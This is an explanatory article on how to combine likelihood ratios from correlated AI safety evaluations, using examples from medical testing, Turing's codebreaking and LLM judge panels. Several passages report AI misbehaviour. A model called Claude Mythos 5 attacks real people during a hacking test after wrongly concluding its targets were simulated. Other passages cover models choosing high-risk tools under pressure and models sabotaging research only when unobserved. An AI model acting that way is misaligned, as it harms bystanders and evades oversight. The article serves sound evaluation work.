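# Combining Likelihood Ratios from Correlated Indicators of AI Danger

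## Likelihood ratios and posterior odds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Doctors use likelihood ratios to interpret diagnostic tests. The same arithmetic applies to AI evaluations, the tests that developers, governments and independent organisations run to find out whether an AI system could do serious harm. The arithmetic is easy for one test but harder for several, because tests of the same system tend to share methods and blind spots. Multiplying their likelihood ratios as if the tests were independent may count the same evidence more than once.

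When three evaluations for a dangerous property come back positive just before an AI company releases a new model, someone on the safety team or at a regulator must estimate how probable it is that the model is dangerous. That probability depends on how probable danger was before the evaluations, how often each one errs, and whether their errors are correlated.

### One positive result

Two numbers describe how well a yes-or-no test works. Its sensitivity is the probability of a positive result when the danger is present. Its specificity is the probability of a negative result when the danger is absent. Both matter, because an alarm that rings constantly has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

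From these two numbers come two likelihood ratios (LRs), LR+ for a positive result and LR− for a negative one. A medical review, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, gives the standard formulas:

LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

LR− = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

A useful test has an LR+ above 1, with no upper limit, and an LR− between 0 and 1. If LR− is 0, a negative result rules out the disease.

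Suppose an AI evaluation has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Dangerous systems test positive 80% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time, so LR+ is 0.80/0.10 = 8, and a positive result is eight times as probable from a dangerous system as from a safe one. Dangerous systems test negative 20% of the time and safe ones 90% of the time, so LR− is 0.20/0.90, or about 0.222. A positive result alone is not enough to conclude that a system is probably dangerous, because the probability of danger also depends on the prior, which is the probability of danger before seeing the result.

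Odds make the calculation short. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. Write D for "the system is dangerous" and E for the evidence, and read the vertical bar as "given". Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, yields one line for danger and one for its absence:

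P(D | E) = P(D) × P(E | D) / P(E)

P(not D | E) = P(not D) × P(E | not D) / P(E)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, and leaves the odds form of the rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | D) / P(E | not D)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. With a prior of 1% and one positive result, the posterior odds are 8 to 99, which is a probability of 8/107, or 7.5%. Counting systems gives the same probability. If 1,000 of 100,000 systems are dangerous, the test flags 800 of them and 9,900 safe ones, so 800 of the 10,700 flagged systems are dangerous. A negative result would lower the probability from 1% to about 0.2%.

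One advantage of this method is that an evaluator can report a likelihood ratio and let each reader supply a prior. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a review of a test for a brain disorder, notes that likelihood ratios are largely independent of how common a disease is. They can still depend on the mix of cases, because a test that catches severe cases may miss mild ones. Similarly, if evaluators measure a test's sensitivity on models they trained to misbehave, the result might not apply to a model that came to misbehave in some other way.

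### Weights of evidence

The mathematician Alan Turing used the odds form to break ciphers during the Second World War. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a paper that stayed secret for decades, he called it the factor principle and illustrated it by calculating the odds that a man had died of heart failure. In Turing's figures, which he admitted were made up, one man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. This man died in his bed, which is 8/3 times as common among heart-failure deaths as among others. His father died of heart failure (a factor of 12/5), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (a factor of 10). The three factors multiply to 64, so the posterior odds of heart failure are 16 to 1.

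Cipher work could involve multiplying thousands of factors, so Turing added their logarithms instead. He scored each piece of evidence in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The three facts about the dead man score 4.3, 3.8 and 10, and the prior odds score about −6. The total is 12.1 decibans, which converts back to odds of 16 to 1. The name came from Banbury, where printers produced the sheets on which the codebreakers entered their scores. I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, told the history in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979). Good thought that a deciban or half-deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive.

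Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. His survey *Weight of Evidence* states that initial log-odds plus weight of evidence equals final log-odds. In the invented AI example, the prior of 1% is −20 decibans, each positive result adds 9, and each negative result subtracts 6.5. If the weights of three positive results simply add, the final log-odds are +7 decibans, or odds of about 5 to 1 that the system is dangerous.

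Turing also found that if a hypothesis is false, the likelihood ratio in its favour must average 1 over all possible results. In the example, safe systems produce a ratio of 8 one time in ten and 0.222 nine times in ten, so the average is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. An evaluator whose ratios don't average 1 in this way has made an arithmetic mistake or left out a possible result.

The check works on one test at a time, so it cannot show whether the weights of several tests may be added. For adding them, Turing also required the three facts about the dead man to be independent of one another among men who died of heart failure, and among men who died of something else. He sometimes relaxed this requirement in practice. When he scored a column of cipher letters against a possible key, he treated each letter as separate evidence and remarked that this was "not quite correct" but a useful approximation.

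Good's survey adds that the condition usually requires both hypotheses to be simple, meaning that each one fixes the probability of every possible result. "This die is fair" is simple, but "this AI system is dangerous" is not, because it covers both systems that would misbehave openly and systems that would hide it, which produce very different test results. A positive result on one test makes the open kind more likely, and so makes a positive result on the next test more likely too.

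### Three positive results

For several results taken together, the likelihood ratio always breaks up as follows:

joint LR = LR of result 1 × LR of result 2 given result 1 × LR of result 3 given results 1 and 2

A clinical guide, *Likelihood ratios*, gives a simpler method for a series of tests, multiplying the pre-test odds by each test's ratio in turn. This is correct when the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that among dangerous systems, and separately among safe ones, one test's result does not help predict another's. Each test's ratio is then the same whatever the other tests show. In the invented example, three positives give a combined ratio of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, so the posterior odds are 512 to 99 and the probability of danger is 84%.

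Now suppose that the later evaluations repeat the first one, with the same prompts and the same grader, and always reproduce its result. If the first is positive, every repeat will be positive whether the system is dangerous or safe, so each repeat has a likelihood ratio of 1/1 = 1. The joint ratio is 8 × 1 × 1 = 8, and the probability of danger stays at 7.5% however many times the company repeats the evaluation.

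| Results so far | Joint LR if conditionally independent | Probability of danger | Joint LR if later tests repeat the first | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 8 | 7.5% | 8 | 7.5% |
| Two positives | 64 | 39% | 8 | 7.5% |
| Three positives | 512 | 84% | 8 | 7.5% |

Every test in the table has the same sensitivity and specificity, so those figures alone don't determine which half of the table applies. Most real evaluations fall between the two cases, and even partial dependence can change the result substantially.

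The right check for dependence between two tests is whether their results correlate among dangerous systems or among safe ones, taken separately. Across all the systems that a company has examined, two good tests of the same danger ought to correlate, since both respond to the danger. Suppose half the systems in a group are dangerous, and two conditionally independent tests have the error rates above. Each test flags 45% of the group. But 89% of the systems that one test flags are dangerous, so the other test flags 72% of those systems. Multiplying the two ratios is still correct despite this strong correlation, because it disappears once the dangerous and safe systems are separated. Each test flags 80% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the safe ones, whatever the other test found.

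The trouble comes from correlation that remains after the sorting. For example, both tests might rely on one automated grader that misclassifies harmless discussion of malware as a plan of attack. A safe system that often discusses malware will then fail both tests for the same reason, so the second failure adds very little evidence to the first.

Sorting systems by their true state requires knowing that state. Medicine sometimes has a gold standard, a reference test that doctors accept as correct. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows how to use one to test whether conditional independence holds. The same paper notes that assuming conditional independence simplifies the calculations most when no gold standard exists. Those are also the cases where the assumption is hardest to check, and they include most AI evaluation.

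### What the tests measure and what "danger" means

The two broad kinds of AI evaluation are capability evaluations, which test what a system can do when it tries, and propensity evaluations, which test what it tends to do when it has a choice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a similar philosophical definition of capability, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried. A system can have a dangerous propensity without the matching capability. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated access to powerful tools and found that under pressure the models frequently chose the high-risk ones, though they lacked the capability to carry out such actions unaided.

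METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to judge how far it could speed up AI research. METR had access to the model for ten business days before its release and tested it on five tasks, including a constrained version of a popular competition in AI research and development. METR's summary does not assess the model's alignment, roughly whether it pursues the goals that people intend.

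*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a current example of work on propensity. During an AISI test of hacking skill in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. The investigators built simulated copies of the test and studied how the model acted and reasoned in them. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people.

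The original incident also shows that one test can supply evidence of both kinds. AISI set out to measure a capability but also got evidence of a propensity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Treating those nine runs as nine separate positive tests would be a mistake, because they involved one model and one evaluation. If the reasoning that Järviniemi and colleagues describe lay behind several of them, those runs also share a cause.

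The sensitivity of real evaluations is often unknown. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory. It acknowledges that the method might miss a model prone to sabotage, since such a model might act only when confident it would not be caught. A sensitivity estimate like the 0.80 in the invented example would have to account for those misses, and it is hard to see how anyone could count them.

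A more basic requirement is to define "danger". Sensitivity is the probability that a test flags a dangerous system, and specificity is the probability that it clears a safe one, so neither has a value until the two groups are defined. A usable definition names an outcome and a period. For example, "within twelve months of its release, this model will carry out a cyberattack that causes more than $100 million of damage" is roughly precise enough. Whether that comes true depends on the model's opportunities as well as its capabilities and propensities. Extending the period to five years would raise the prior and could change the likelihood ratio of every test.

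METR stated two hypotheses before presenting its evidence. The first was that Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. The second was that AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while Anthropic was developing the model. A high score on the five tasks is fairly direct evidence for the hypothesis about the present and weaker evidence for the one about the past, so the score needs a separate likelihood ratio for each.

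The prior similarly depends on the choice of reference group. Good pointed out that an accused person's initial probability of guilt is far smaller if the court treats the accused as a random inhabitant of the world than if it starts from the town where the crime took place. A 1% prior for an AI system has to be 1% of some group, and "all models ever released" will give a different figure from "models as capable as this one".

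The "safe" side of the comparison needs as much care, as an example from Turing shows. Three messages in a new cipher all have the letters V and G in the 17th and 18th places. Turing put the prior probability of a general rule requiring this at one in five million. If there is no rule and the letters are random, each message has a one in 676 chance of showing that pair, so three matches bring the odds to about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. He then called this argument partly fallacious because it allowed for only two possibilities. The pair might have been fixed for that day only, or VG might have stood for a common pair such as TH. Either would make three matches far more likely without a general rule. Similarly, a safe AI system may have a harmless trait that makes it fail all three tests. An evaluator who leaves such systems out of the "safe" group will set the joint likelihood ratio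 too high.

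## What goes wrong when dependent tests are multiplied

Test B's published sensitivity and specificity describe how it performs on all dangerous systems and all safe ones. If test A has already come back positive, the calculation needs something else, namely how B performs on the systems that A flags. For two positive results, the earlier formula for the joint ratio, known as the chain rule, becomes:

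joint LR = [P(A+ | dangerous) / P(A+ | safe)] × [P(B+ | A+, dangerous) / P(B+ | A+, safe)]

Multiplying the published ratios puts the wrong number in the second bracket unless the tests are conditionally independent. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, a paper on COVID-19 testing, describes the usual pattern. When tests A and B are positively dependent, B is more sensitive among people who tested positive on A and less sensitive among those who tested negative. B's false-positive rate can shift in the same way. A positive on B is weaker evidence after a positive on A if B's false-positive rate rises by a larger proportion than its sensitivity.

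### Two yes-or-no tests

A covariance measures this dependence. Here it is the amount by which two positives coincide more often than they would under conditional independence. Dangerous and safe systems can have different covariances, so the calculation needs both. Write S for a test's sensitivity, F for its false-positive rate, c for the covariance among dangerous systems and k for the covariance among safe ones. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, give the probability of every pair of results and credit the approach to a 1985 paper by Vacek. In the present notation:

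| Results | Probability if dangerous | Probability if safe |
|---|---|---|
| A positive, B positive | S_A × S_B + c | F_A × F_B + k |
| A positive, B negative | S_A × (1 − S_B) − c | F_A × (1 − F_B) − k |
| A negative, B positive | (1 − S_A) × S_B − c | (1 − F_A) × F_B − k |
| A negative, B negative | (1 − S_A) × (1 − S_B) + c | (1 − F_A) × (1 − F_B) + k |

A positive covariance makes the tests agree more often but doesn't change either test's own error rates. For example, adding the two rows in which A is positive cancels c and leaves S_A. So an evaluator who validates each test separately learns nothing about c or k, however many systems they use.

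Both covariances have a ceiling. Two positives can't coincide more often than the less sensitive test comes back positive, so c is at most the smaller sensitivity minus the product of the two. For two tests with the sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90 used in the invented example so far, the ceilings are 0.16 for c and 0.09 for k. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* sets each covariance at the midpoint of its range to simulate a moderate degree of dependence. When the tests have identical error rates, the midpoint is a correlation of 0.5, which makes c = 0.08 and k = 0.045. With a 1% prior, the results are:

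| Results | Probability if dangerous | Probability if safe | Joint LR | Product of separate LRs | Probability of danger from joint LR | Probability of danger from product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.72 | 0.055 | 13.1 | 64 | 11.7% | 39% |
| A positive, B negative | 0.08 | 0.045 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| A negative, B positive | 0.08 | 0.045 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
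| Both negative | 0.12 | 0.855 | 0.14 | 0.049 | 0.14% | 0.05% |

The chain rule gives the same 13.1. Among systems that A flags, B flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 55% of the safe ones, so the second positive has a ratio of 0.90/0.55, or 1.64, and 8 × 1.64 = 13.1. In Turing's units, the second positive adds about 2 decibans instead of 9. But if B disagrees with A, B's result keeps its full published ratio. This is specific to the example, in which the tests have the same error rates and the correlation is the same among dangerous and safe systems.

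Multiplying the likelihood ratios goes wrong mostly because it underestimates how many safe systems both tests flag. Of 100,000 systems, 1,000 are dangerous, and both tests flag 720 of those and 5,445 of the safe ones. If the tests were independent within each group, as multiplying requires, both would flag about 640 dangerous systems and 990 safe ones. The figure for safe systems is too low by a factor of 5.5.

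Multiplying also makes two negative results look more reassuring than they are. It implies that 40 of the 1,000 dangerous systems will pass both tests, but the true number is 120. Suppose a company releases a model only if the probability of danger is below 0.1%. After two negatives, multiplying gives a probability of 0.05%, so the company would release the model even though the correct figure, 0.14%, is above its limit.

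### When the product overstates the evidence

Dividing the joint likelihood ratio for two positives by the product of the separate ratios gives a correction factor:

joint LR / product = [1 + c/(S_A × S_B)] / [1 + k/(F_A × F_B)]

The product is too large whenever this factor is below 1, which happens when k/(F_A × F_B) is greater than c/(S_A × S_B). In the example, k/(F_A × F_B) is 0.045/0.01 = 4.5, and c/(S_A × S_B) is 0.08/0.64 = 0.125. The factor is 1.125/5.5, or about 0.205, which reduces the combined likelihood ratio from 64 to 13.1.

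Good tests nearly always meet this condition if their false alarms correlate at all. Two false alarms rarely coincide when tests are independent, so even a small covariance multiplies how often they do. Correlation can't make joint detections much more frequent because they are already common. With these error rates, a given correlation among safe systems produces a proportional increase in double positives 36 times as large as the same correlation does among dangerous ones. If the correlation among safe systems is above 0.028, the product overstates the evidence from two positives no matter how strongly the tests correlate among dangerous systems.

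When both tests are negative, the product overstates the reassurance if c/[(1 − S_A)(1 − S_B)] is greater than k/[(1 − F_A)(1 − F_B)]. In the example these are 2 and 0.056, so it does. Whether two alarms deserve much weight therefore depends mostly on how the tests behave on safe systems, while their behavior on dangerous systems matters more for two passes. A company that has studied its evaluations only on harmless models may be able to correct the product for two alarms, but it has no basis for doing so for two passes.

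Even a correlation of 0.1 in both groups, which many people would treat as zero, cuts the joint ratio for two positives from 64 to 34.5 and the probability of danger from 39% to 26%.

### Where the covariance comes from

Dendukuri and Joseph use a parasitic disease to explain the dependence. Parasites are easier to find in a stool examination under a microscope when the case is severe, because there are more of them. If severity also affects a second test, the two tests will tend to detect and miss the same patients. Their second model gives each patient a hidden "intensity" that shifts the chance of a positive on every test. The tests are independent given the true disease state and the intensity, but they are correlated when the analyst doesn't know the intensity.

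A hidden trait can do the same among safe AI systems, as with the grader that mistakes talk of malware for a planned attack. Suppose one safe system in ten often discusses malware and fails each test about 74% of the time, while other safe systems fail each test about 3% of the time. Suppose also that the tests are independent within each group. Each test then has an overall false-positive rate of 10%, but 5.5% of safe systems fail both, as in the table. Nearly all of those double failures come from the systems that often discuss malware.

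*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated traits that influence two tests and found that ignoring the dependence generally caused little bias, even when the trait had a moderate effect. This is reassuring for a researcher estimating the accuracy of two tests, but much less so for someone judging a single system that has failed both. The posterior for that system depends on how often two false alarms coincide, and because this probability is small, a modest covariance can multiply it.

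With a gold standard, researchers can estimate c and k by tabulating how often the tests agree within each group. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) uses such tables to estimate a separate pair of covariances for each study it combines.

Without a gold standard, the counts of positive and negative results can't determine how accurate two tests are or how strongly they depend on each other. Dendukuri and Joseph analysed 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada who had a stool examination and a blood test for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm. Both tests were positive for 38 people, only the blood test for 87, only the stool examination for 2, and neither for 35. The infection rate would be 25% judging by the stool results alone and 77% judging by the blood results alone. Because the total is fixed, only three of the four counts are independent, but there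 are seven unknowns: the infection rate, two sensitivities, two specificities and two covariances. Testing more refugees wouldn't help, because infinitely many combinations of these values fit the counts equally well. The answer therefore depends heavily on what the analyst believed about the tests beforehand.

### Many correlated scores

Errors from dependence grow with the number of tests. The clearest case is a set of n evaluations that each return a numerical score. Assume that the scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 1, that they average 0 for safe systems and d for dangerous ones, and that any two of them have the same correlation r within each group. For a single score x, the formula for the normal distribution gives:

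log LR = d × (x − d/2)

A score halfway between the two averages is evidence for neither side. If m is the mean of the n scores, adding up their separate log ratios gives:

naive log LR = n × d × (m − d/2)

The correct calculation also needs only the mean. The gaps between one score and another have the same distribution in dangerous and safe systems, and they are independent of the mean, so they carry no information about danger. What changes is how precise the mean is. Its variance combines n variances of 1 with n(n − 1) covariances of r:

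variance of m = [n + n(n − 1)r] / n² = [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The log ratio for a normal quantity is inversely proportional to its variance, so:

true log LR = n × d × (m − d/2) / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The naive log ratio is therefore too large by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, whatever the scores are. This factor rises from 1 when r is 0 to n when r is 1, because all the scores are then copies of one another.

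Suppose ten evaluations each favour danger by 2 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. Multiplying their likelihood ratios gives about 1,000, or 30 decibans. To correct for the correlation, we divide the decibans by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, which leaves about 5.5 decibans, a ratio of 3.5. Starting from a 1% prior, multiplying puts the probability of danger at 91%, while the correct figure is 3.4%.

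Dividing n by the same factor gives an effective number of tests:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

For the ten evaluations this is 1.8. Adding a hundred more with the same correlation would raise it to 1.98, and it can never exceed 1/r, which is 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this kind of limit for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They found that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the ceiling on their combined precision tends to be very low.

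The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no tests. For the pair in the table, it gives an effective number of 1.33 and a joint ratio of 16 for two positives, but the true ratio is 13.1. For one positive and one negative, it gives a ratio of 1.47 instead of 1.78.

### The effective number of AI judges

Researchers have recently applied the formula to panels of language models that grade other models' output. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The main experiment used 1,000 items and took the majority opinion of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise that number above about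 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, but Kohli's model of independent voting predicted 99.99%. The odds that a unanimous verdict was right were therefore about 10 to 1, while assuming independence would have given about 10,000 to 1.

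The formula assumes that every pair of judges has roughly the same correlation, but Kohli's pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. A second method without that assumption gave 2.16, so the uneven correlations made little difference here. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that the formula describes the averaging of errors that have been put on a common scale, and that it applies directly to raw errors only if all the judges' errors have the same variance. The formula also describes the panel as a whole, so it can't replace directly measuring how often unanimous verdicts are right.

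*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shopping. It found an average error correlation of 0.36 and an effective number of about 2.6 independent judges. Configurations from the same model family correlated at 0.53, and those from different families at 0.34. The panel outperformed every individual judge, so a panel with a low effective number can still be useful, but it would be a mistake to count its agreement as 21 separate confirmations.

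### Good rankings and bad probabilities

Machine learning researchers have long used the naive Bayes classifier, a simple program for sorting cases into classes. It multiplies the probabilities of a case's attributes as if the attributes were conditionally independent given the class. This assumption is usually false, but the classifier often works well anyway. Hand and Yu (2001) reviewed the evidence for this, and the explanations researchers have offered, in *Idiot's Bayes*.

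Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, compared naive Bayes with three more sophisticated programs on 28 datasets. Naive Bayes classified 79.1% of cases correctly on average, and the other three between 76.2% and 77.6%. To check whether this was because the attributes happened to be nearly independent, Domingos and Pazzani measured the dependence between them and found a lot of it. In a set of echocardiogram records, 86% of the attributes depended substantially on at least one other, and naive Bayes was still the most accurate. Across the datasets, the average amount of dependence explained 4% or less of the variation in how naive Bayes performed relative to each of the other programs.

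They explain that a classifier can choose the likelier class without estimating its probability accurately. If the true probability of a class is 0.51 and naive Bayes puts it at 0.99, the estimate is far off but the choice is correct. They also work through a case in which one attribute is an exact copy of another, so the classifier counts the same evidence twice. It still makes the best choice except in two narrow ranges of the probabilities.

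That result assumes that the two classes are equally common, so it is less reassuring when danger is rare. Double counting inflates the evidence without changing the prior, and a strong prior against danger is often all that keeps the posterior odds below even. In the earlier example of repeated evaluations, counting one positive three times changes the verdict as well as the probability.

Multiplying dependent tests distorts rankings less than it distorts probabilities. When the scores are equally correlated, the naive log ratio is a fixed multiple of the true one, so it ranks systems with the same prior correctly. A safety team could therefore use it without correction to decide which of fifty models to examine first, but not to decide whether any of them exceeds a 10% probability of danger.

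In *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, Zadrozny and Elkan study a charity's decision about which past donors to write to. Each request cost $0.68, so it was worth sending only if the probability of a donation times its expected size exceeded that. About 5% of the donors gave. Naive Bayes ranked the donors very well by how likely they were to give, but its probabilities were too extreme, which they attribute to positive correlation among the attributes.

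To correct the probabilities, they sorted the training cases by score, divided them into ten equal groups and replaced each score with the share of people in its group who had donated. The correction kept the ranking, except that cases in the same group became tied.

| Method | Squared error on the test set (lower is better) | Profit on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, uncorrected | 0.1011 | $9,531 |
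| Writing to everyone | not comparable | $10,560 |
| Giving every donor the average probability | 0.0960 | $12,252 |
| Naive Bayes, corrected | 0.0953 | $14,642 |

Using the uncorrected probabilities to choose whom to write to earned less than writing to everyone, and less than ignoring the attributes. Correcting the same scores raised earnings by about 54%. On a second dataset, CoIL, the correction reduced the squared error from 0.134 to 0.107, compared with an error of 0.112 from giving everyone the average probability.

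Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, report that naive Bayes pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1, and that neural networks do not have this bias. Bennett, in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes’ Posterior Estimates*, found evidence that naive Bayes probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially as documents get longer, because each new word is counted as new information even when it adds none. A reader of a long evaluation report can become overconfident in the same way by treating every worrying transcript in it as a separate finding.

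Zadrozny and Elkan's correction would be attractive for AI evaluations, but they had 95,412 training cases with known outcomes, and nobody has a remotely comparable collection of AI systems known to be dangerous or safe.

### Dependence that adds evidence

So far dependence has mostly weakened the evidence, but it can also strengthen it. Suppose an automated grader rates how harmful a model's behaviour is, but is harsher on some days than on others. The evaluator also has the grader rate a fixed set of harmless transcripts written by people. This second score does not depend on the model under test, so its own likelihood ratio is always 1, but it shows how harsh the grader is that day.

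Let x be the model's score and y the score for the harmless transcripts, both with a standard deviation of 1. Danger raises the average of x from 0 to 1 and leaves y unchanged, and the two scores have a correlation of r = 0.8 in both groups. Subtracting 0.8y from x removes the noise that they share. The variance of what remains is 1 − r² = 0.36, and the gap between dangerous and safe systems is still 1, so:

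joint log LR = (x − 0.8y − 0.5) / 0.36

A score of x = 1.5 alone has a likelihood ratio of 2.7. If the grader was behaving normally (y = 0), the joint ratio is 16. If it was unusually harsh (y = 1.5), the joint ratio is 0.57, so the same score becomes weak evidence that the model is safe. Multiplying the separate ratios gives 2.7 in both cases, because y alone provides no evidence. On average, the pair provides as much evidence as 2.8 independent copies of x.

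The earlier rule that correlation shrinks the evidence relied on all the scores being equally informative. Suppose danger raises one score by d₁ and another by d₂, with d₁ and d₂ both positive or zero. A positive correlation then makes the pair more informative than it would be under independence if:

r > 2 × d₁ × d₂ / (d₁² + d₂²)

When d₁ and d₂ are equal, the right-hand side is 1, which no correlation can exceed. When d₂ is a quarter of d₁, any correlation above 0.47 helps. An evaluator who discards a weak test because it correlates strongly with a good one may lose the best available measure of the good test's noise.

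Negative correlation also helps when the tests are equally informative. Two graders might raise false alarms for opposite reasons, one because a model's answers are long and the other because they are short. If each has a false-positive rate of 10%, a correlation of just −0.11 among safe systems would mean that no safe system tests positive on both, so two positives would prove danger.

Sometimes the way test results depend on each other is itself evidence. Suppose an evaluator asks a system two differently worded yes-or-no questions about what it did during a task. Honest and dishonest systems each answer "yes" half the time, so each answer alone has a likelihood ratio of 1. But honest systems give consistent answers 90% of the time, and dishonest ones only 50%. An inconsistent pair therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.10 = 5 in favour of dishonesty, whereas multiplying the two separate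 ratios gives 1.

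## Serial and parallel testing rules

Many organisations never calculate a joint likelihood ratio. They decide in advance which combinations of results will count as a positive verdict, and act on that verdict. *Evaluation of Two PCR Tests for Coxiella burnetii Detection*, a study of dairy herds, gives the usual names for two such rules. Under the serial rule (a logical AND), the verdict is positive only if every test is positive. Under the parallel rule (a logical OR), one positive test is enough.

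A positive verdict here means "treat this system as dangerous". Companies often state their rules as conditions for release instead, which can make a parallel rule look like an AND rule. For example, "We release a model only if it passes every test" is a parallel rule for danger, because a single failed test stops the release.

### How accurate each rule is

The accuracy of both rules follows from the table of joint probabilities for two tests. A serial verdict is positive only when both tests are positive, and a parallel verdict is negative only when both are negative. With the same symbols as before (S for sensitivity, F for the false-positive rate, c and k for the covariances among dangerous and safe systems):

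serial sensitivity = S_A × S_B + c

serial specificity = 1 − (F_A × F_B + k)

parallel sensitivity = 1 − [(1 − S_A) × (1 − S_B) + c]

parallel specificity = (1 − F_A) × (1 − F_B) + k

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of an intestinal disease in French sheep, uses equivalent formulas to combine a blood test with a faecal one. For the two tests in the invented example, they give:

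| Rule | Sensitivity if independent | Specificity if independent | Sensitivity at correlation 0.5 | Specificity at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Serial | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.945 |
| Parallel | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.855 |

People choose the serial rule to avoid false alarms and the parallel rule to avoid misses, but positive dependence between the tests reduces both benefits. Compared with one test, the serial rule adds 0.09 to specificity if the tests are independent, but only 0.045 at a correlation of 0.5. The parallel rule adds 0.16 to sensitivity if the tests are independent and 0.08 at a correlation of 0.5. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) describes the same pattern in veterinary testing.

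The benefit halves exactly because the correlation is one half. When two tests have the same error rates and a correlation of r among safe systems, k equals r × F × (1 − F), so the serial rule's gain in specificity is:

F − F² − r × F × (1 − F) = (1 − r) × F × (1 − F)

The parallel rule's gain in sensitivity shrinks by the same factor of 1 − r, as do its loss of specificity and the serial rule's loss of sensitivity. At a correlation of 0.5, the serial rule therefore misses 28% of dangerous systems, compared with 36% if the tests were independent. As r approaches 1, the company still pays for two tests, but either rule performs like a single test.

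Dependence of this kind occurs in practice. *Log-linear and logistic modeling of dependence among diagnostic tests* (2000) analysed three livestock diseases for which each animal's true state was known and earlier work had found moderate to high dependence between the sensitivities of the blood tests. But the researchers chose these diseases partly because of that dependence, so the paper is poor evidence of how common it is.

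Tests can also be negatively dependent, in which case the parallel rule catches more dangerous systems than the independent formula predicts. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of two COVID-19 tests. A PCR test detects the virus, while an antibody test detects antibodies, which can take weeks to develop. By then the PCR test is likely to be negative, so each test tends to catch people the other misses. In the invented example, a covariance of −0.04 among dangerous systems would mean that none of them passes both tests, so the parallel rule would catch them all. A company might get some of this benefit by pairing a test for open misbehaviour with one designed to catch concealment.

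The dairy study shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Researchers tested 95 herds in Finistère, France, for *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, using milk from the bulk tank and dust from the barn. In 146 of 380 pairs of tests (38%), both were positive. The tests agreed in 69% of pairs, so both were negative in about 31%. In another 18%, only the dust was positive. The serial rule would therefore count 38% of the pairs as positive and the parallel rule about 69%.

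*Evaluation of Two PCR Tests for Coxiella burnetii Detection* reports that when the two samples disagreed, the positive one contained about half as many bacteria as when both were positive. The bacterial count looks like the hidden "intensity" that Dendukuri and Joseph used to explain dependence between tests.

### The order of testing

"Serial" can also describe a schedule in which one test runs before another, which is a separate choice from the decision rule. If test A runs first, the tester can skip test B when A is negative under the AND rule, or when A is positive under the OR rule, because the verdict is already settled. As long as running A doesn't change how B turns out, neither the schedule nor the order affects the sensitivity or specificity of the verdict.

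The order does affect the cost of testing, because the first test determines how many systems need the second. With the invented tests and a 1% prior, A flags 10,700 of every 100,000 systems. If A goes first, a company using the AND rule would run B on those 10,700, and a company using the OR rule would run B on the other 89,300.

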